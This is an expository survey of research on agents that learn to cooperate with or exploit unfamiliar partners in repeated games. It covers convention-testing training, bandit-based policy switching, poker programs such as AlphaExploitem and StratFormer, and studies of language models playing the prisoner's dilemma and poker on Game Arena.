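An agent can struggle to cooperate with unknown partners even when they are all rational. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, consider a group whose members all have low external regret against anyone and reach a good equilibrium whenever they play one another. An outsider can still fail, because the members may open each game with an agreed sequence of moves from which they learn what their partners want. With three actions and a sequence of four moves, a newcomer who guesses has one chance in 81 of matching it. If she fails, the members may play cautiously and never reveal their preferences.

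She can learn the opening moves by watching members play one another, but the number of recorded games she would need to copy their behaviour for a whole game grows exponentially with the game's length. Loftin and colleagues therefore have her imitate a member only until the pair have reached good play. She then commits to a strategy that makes continued cooperation worthwhile for her partner. Since he has low external regret against anyone, he must either keep cooperating or find something at least about as good for himself. Low external regret led players to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, but here it lets her predict her partner well enough to lead him.

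The main factor in the number of recorded games the joining agent needs is N^(2(k + 1)), where N is the number of actions and k is the number of rounds she imitates. With two actions and three rounds of imitation, this factor is 256, whether the game lasts ten rounds or a thousand.

### Testing whether a partner will follow

Without such recordings, the agent can test whether her partner is able to change. In the unequal corridor, suppose that T rounds remain and that he copies her previous move with probability q and otherwise always keeps right. She keeps left for two rounds, because he can't respond until the second. If he follows, the team scores 0 once and then 2 a round, which is T − 2 points more than it would have scored by keeping right. If he doesn't, she goes back to the right and the team has lost 2 points. The expected gain is

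q(T − 2) − 2(1 − q) = qT − 2

With 20 rounds left, the test is worthwhile if the chance that he will follow is above 10%.

Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, train agents to make such tests. They object that the usual training partners each have one fixed convention, so an agent trained with them learns only to follow. Their method has four steps:

1. They train many partners by self-play, each of which ends up with a fixed convention.
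2. They pair these partners with one another and group them into conventions according to how well they score together.
3. They train adaptive partners, each of which can follow only some of the conventions.
4. They train the final agent with partners of differing adaptability. To score well, it has to find out which conventions a new partner can follow and lead him to the best of them.

The final agent did better than earlier methods with partners who could follow several conventions. By contrast, *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) groups training partners by strategy, infers a new partner's intentions from its behaviour and adapts to them.

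Sriraman and colleagues assume that a new partner is equally likely to follow any of the conventions they found. They also assume that two agents with the same convention can always work together, which fails when the players need different roles and nothing in the task tells them who should take which. A partner whose convention never came up in training is another missing type for their agent.

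## Neural networks and language models that adapt during play

Sriraman and colleagues trained their agent with many partners, and it learned when to test a partner and which tests were worth making, without a hand-written rule. Other researchers have trained poker programs in the same way. They let a neural network, a program with many adjustable values, play many opponents, and they change the values so that it wins more. The network's input includes the record of play so far. The values stay fixed after training, but the agent can still adapt to an unfamiliar opponent because its moves depend on that record.

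The pool of training opponents acts as the agent's prior. Suppose a network trains at rock-paper-scissors against two opponents, each met equally often. One plays rock 60% of the time, the other plays scissors 60% of the time, and both split the rest evenly between their other two moves. The most profitable strategy on average is to play rock, switching to paper only while the opponent has shown rock more often than scissors. Now the network faces a new opponent who plays paper 60% of the time and also splits the rest evenly. Both training opponents play paper equally often, so the network learns nothing from seeing it. On average, it still plays rock in at least half of the rounds, with an expected loss of 0.4 points in each.

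### Switching between a greedy and a cautious policy

Fu, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Greedy when Sure and Conservative when Uncertain about the Opponents*, guard against such strangers with a second policy. Before play, they train one network to turn an opponent's strategy into an embedding, a short list of numbers that describes it. They train another to play a best response to whatever embedding it receives. Then the agent meets an opponent and does the following:

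1. It updates a belief over embeddings from the moves it sees. It never has to decide which training opponent this one is, as an agent with a list of types does.
2. It computes a greedy policy, the trained response to its current belief.
3. It chooses between the greedy policy and a fixed, conservative one with a bandit algorithm built for opponents who may be malicious, as EXP3 is.

Fu and colleagues prove a better regret bound for this mixture than for following either policy throughout. How well the mixture protects the agent depends on the bandit algorithm. With EXP3, two options and 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, the regret bound is about 333 points. Against the opponent who plays rock half the time, a greedy policy that had learned to play paper would earn nearly 2,500 points, so the agent could expect more than 2,100. If the greedy policy kept losing, the agent would do at most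 about 333 points worse than equal mixing. With Müller and colleagues' algorithm, the agent risks only two points but needs millions of rounds before it exploits this opponent freely.

*Exp3.P-Based Autonomous Decision Algorithm Against Nonstationary Opponents With Partially Known Policies* uses nearly the same design, with a variant of EXP3 making the choice, and also proves a regret bound. In both designs, the bandit can only pick the better of two policies. If the opponent is unlike anyone in the pool, the agent can switch to the conservative policy but can't develop a new response to that opponent.

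### Learning from past hands of poker

*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) builds on AlphaHoldem, an earlier poker program that treats each hand independently. Its network takes as input the visible cards, the betting in the current hand, and every action and revealed card from earlier hands against the same opponent. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, condenses each earlier hand into a list of numbers, then combines these lists into a description of the whole session.

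The agent trained in sessions of 100 hands against three groups of opponents: a small league of its own strongest past versions, a wider set of past versions that included weak ones, and weak players that the researchers had written by hand. The handwritten players included a "maniac" who nearly always raises and a "folder" who nearly always folds.

To test the agent, Murgoci and colleagues wrote more weak players that it had never played against. The table gives average winnings per hand. The paper uses both chips and big blinds, which appear to be the same unit. The last column averages the paper's figures for a perfect response to each opponent.

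| Game and opponents | Equilibrium strategy | Agent without the record | Agent with the record | Perfect response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, from training | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Leduc, from training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

The third and fourth columns show results for the same trained network, with the record of past hands hidden or visible. Hiding the record cut the agent's winnings in Leduc poker by about half, which is good evidence that it adapts to its opponent.

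Murgoci and colleagues conclude that this ability carries over to new opponents, because the agent won as much from them in Leduc as from familiar ones. But the new opponents were weaker. The agent won about 72% of what a perfect response would have won from familiar Leduc opponents, and 60% from new ones. In Kuhn poker the share fell from about 94% to about half. Many of the new opponents also closely resembled the old ones. One was a maniac that raised 75% of the time instead of 95%. Only one new opponent changed style during a session, switching between maniac and folder every 50 hands.

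Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, train a transformer for Leduc poker in stages. The network first learns to imitate an equilibrium strategy. Next it learns to predict the opponent's moves, while the agent plays the equilibrium strategy with 15% random moves, so that the network also sees how opponents answer unusual play. In the last stage, it learns to imitate a mixture of the equilibrium strategy and the best response to the current opponent. The weight on the equilibrium strategy is

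λ = 0.35 × max(0, 1 − ε/0.40)

where ε is the opponent's exploitability in big blinds per hand. For an opponent with an exploitability of 0.15, λ is about 0.22. Above 0.40 it is zero, and the network imitates the best response alone.

The 50 training opponents were distorted versions of the equilibrium strategy that called, folded or raised too often. Caen and colleagues tested the agent on 12 new opponents, made by the same method with different random numbers. The agent did better than the equilibrium strategy against eight of them, and its average gain over that strategy across all 12 was 0.106 big blinds per hand. Most of this came from one extreme maniac, against which the gain was 0.821. The average gain against the other 11 was 0.04, slightly less than the 0.05 the agent lost per hand against the equilibrium strategy itself.

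The network did worst against a player who called a little too often, where its result was 0.171 worse than the equilibrium strategy's. Caen and colleagues suspect that it bluffed too much against someone who rarely folds. They conclude that the network must learn how to use its predictions about an opponent, as well as how to make them accurately. Training on best responses alone, without the separate stages, gave almost the same average gain but doubled the loss to the equilibrium strategy.

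The training target in StratFormer's last stage is the best reply within the current hand. This target does not reward a bet that loses chips now but reveals something useful for later hands, so the network is not trained to explore at a loss. AlphaExploitem learns from its winnings, which could in principle reward such bets, but the experiments measure only how much it earns, not whether it bets to gain information.

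Both papers test safety by playing the agent against an equilibrium strategy. AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even, and StratFormer lost 0.05 a hand. This is a weak test because an equilibrium strategy doesn't adapt to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, even a player who always plays rock breaks even on average against one who mixes the three moves equally. The agents' exploitability would show how much they risk. In Leduc poker, one can compute it for any given record of past hands, as Li and Huang do before every change of strategy.

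### Language models in repeated games

A language model, such as GPT-4, is a network trained on a vast amount of text to continue the text it receives. It can adapt in the same way as these poker programs because the text it reads includes the record of past rounds, although its training text was not chosen to prepare it for opponents.

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested five models, of which GPT-4 was the strongest. Each game lasted ten rounds. In each round, a model received the rules, the payoffs and the history so far, then chose one of two options. Over 1,224 games of many kinds, the researchers divided each model's score by the most it could have earned if both players had played in its favour. GPT-4 scored 0.87 in games like the prisoner's dilemma and 0.80 in games where the players must coordinate but prefer different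 outcomes.

Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 8 and mutual defection gives each 5, while a lone defector gets 10 and the cooperator 0. When an opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. Akata and colleagues call this unforgiving, and it persisted when they reworded the rules and relabelled the options. GPT-4 began to cooperate again when they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

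GPT-4's refusal to forgive raised its score here. A player who cooperates in the first round and defects in the other nine scores 90 against this opponent, while one who cooperates throughout scores 72. GPT-4 may have worked out that the opponent would tolerate anything, or it may simply have followed the grim trigger. An opponent that answered defection with defection would have distinguished these explanations, because GPT-4 would then have lost about 3 points in most rounds by continuing to defect.

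The coordination game gives clearer evidence. Two players choose between football and ballet and score only if they choose the same. GPT-4 gets 10 points for football and 7 for ballet, and its partner the reverse. The partner alternated between the two, as people often do in this game. GPT-4 chose football every time, which earns 50 points in ten rounds, while alternating with the partner would have earned 85. When asked to predict the partner's next move, GPT-4 was right from the fifth round on. So it could predict the partner's moves but didn't use those predictions to choose its own, much as StratFormer failed against the player who called too often. When the researchers had GPT-4 predict the partner's move before choosing its own, it coordinated better, including with human players.

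The first version of this work, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), limited the models' answers to a single token, a word or part of one, so they could not reason in writing. It also had them always give their most probable answer, which would make them easy to exploit in a game like rock-paper-scissors.

Reasoning at length before answering has not made newer language models more cooperative. Li and Shirado, in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models with and without explicit reasoning in six games of cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models cooperated less and were less willing to punish players who broke the group's norms. In repeated games, groups with more reasoning models earned less in total. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that models from different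 companies and generations now compete in similar ways but differ in how they cooperate. An agent that meets an unknown language model in a prisoner's dilemma therefore can't assume that it will behave like the last one.

### Language models at the poker table

The largest tests of language models against one another take place on Game Arena, a platform run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten models available in February 2026 play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. So that the models can adapt, each match lasts 100 hands, and at every decision the model receives the full text of all earlier hands in the match. The researchers instruct the models to play close to equilibrium and depart from it only to exploit the opponent.

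After every hand, both players see each other's cards, even if one of them folded. This removes the main difficulty of learning in ordinary poker, but it also means the test can't show whether a model would pay to see hidden cards.

Each pair of models played 20,000 hands, playing every deal twice with the seats swapped to reduce the effect of luck. GPT-5.2 won the most, at 47 big blinds per 100 hands, and beat all nine others. GPT-5 mini lost 95 per 100 hands.

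The models' styles differed enough for an opponent to notice within a match. When the other player opened with a raise, GPT-5.2 folded 8% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro Preview folded 44% of the time. A player who raises at nearly every opportunity sees about 45 responses to an opening raise in 100 hands, and would expect three or four folds from GPT-5.2 and about 20 from Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

Total winnings don't show whether the models learned it, because a model that played the same good strategy in every hand could also come first. A more informative test gives the same model the record of past hands in some matches and withholds it in others, as Murgoci and colleagues did. *Poker Arena* (2026) includes a memory test of this kind on seven models, but its main conclusion is about how to rank them. Claude won the most chips but came fifth on the average of nine measures of play, while Grok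 came first on that average and second in chips.

By November 2026, Game Arena covered 39 models and ten games. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines the results into one rating per model. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon (361), Claude Fable 5.2 (356) and GPT-6 Astra (313). With a 63-point lead, Carbon should beat Argon about 59% of the time. The poker results cover 28 of the models and stop on 8 October, so the other models are rated only on the remaining games. These include a bargaining game in which two players divide books, hats and basketballs without knowing what each item is worth to the other.

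The method behind these ratings hides much of what an exploiter gains, because it counts a 100-hand poker match as a win, a draw or a loss, whatever the margin. In the earlier tournament, Grok 4 won the third most chips by winning heavily from a few weak opponents, but it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. A rating based on wins alone would give it little credit for those large wins. The method also gives each model a single strength against all opponents, while exploitation means doing unusually well against particular ones.

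The ratings therefore show which current models win, but they don't establish that the models probe their opponents, adapt to them or limit their risk. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how language models take risks in six-player hold'em, but its models see only the current state of the game, so they have no record to learn from. Nobody can compute a language model's exploitability exactly in full Texas hold'em, but in Leduc poker a researcher could ask a model for its move many times in each situation, then calculate the best response to its answers.

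A language model's account of its play is poor evidence that it has a strategy. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that trained an open model on discussions from a public poker forum. The model explained hands more fluently after training, but it showed a shallow understanding of many of the concepts it used. A model that writes that it has spotted a weak opponent may be repeating what poker players usually write.

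### Familiar games and familiar opponents

A model that plays the prisoner's dilemma well may have learned about its opponent, or it may have recognised the game. Its training text probably contains a great deal of published advice on the game, including descriptions of tit-for-tat and the grim trigger. Researchers try to prevent recognition by changing the wording. Akata and colleagues labelled the options with neutral letters and tried several cover stories. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, avoided wording that resembles the game's usual presentation. But the payoffs still have the same order, which is enough to identify a prisoner's dilemma.

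An unusual opponent, such as a player who overlooks one defection and punishes the second forever, would be a better test than unusual wording. Murgoci and colleagues could list every hand-written player in their pool and write new ones outside it. But nobody can list every opponent described in a language model's training data, so even if the model beat an unusual opponent, a researcher couldn't be sure that the opponent was new to it.
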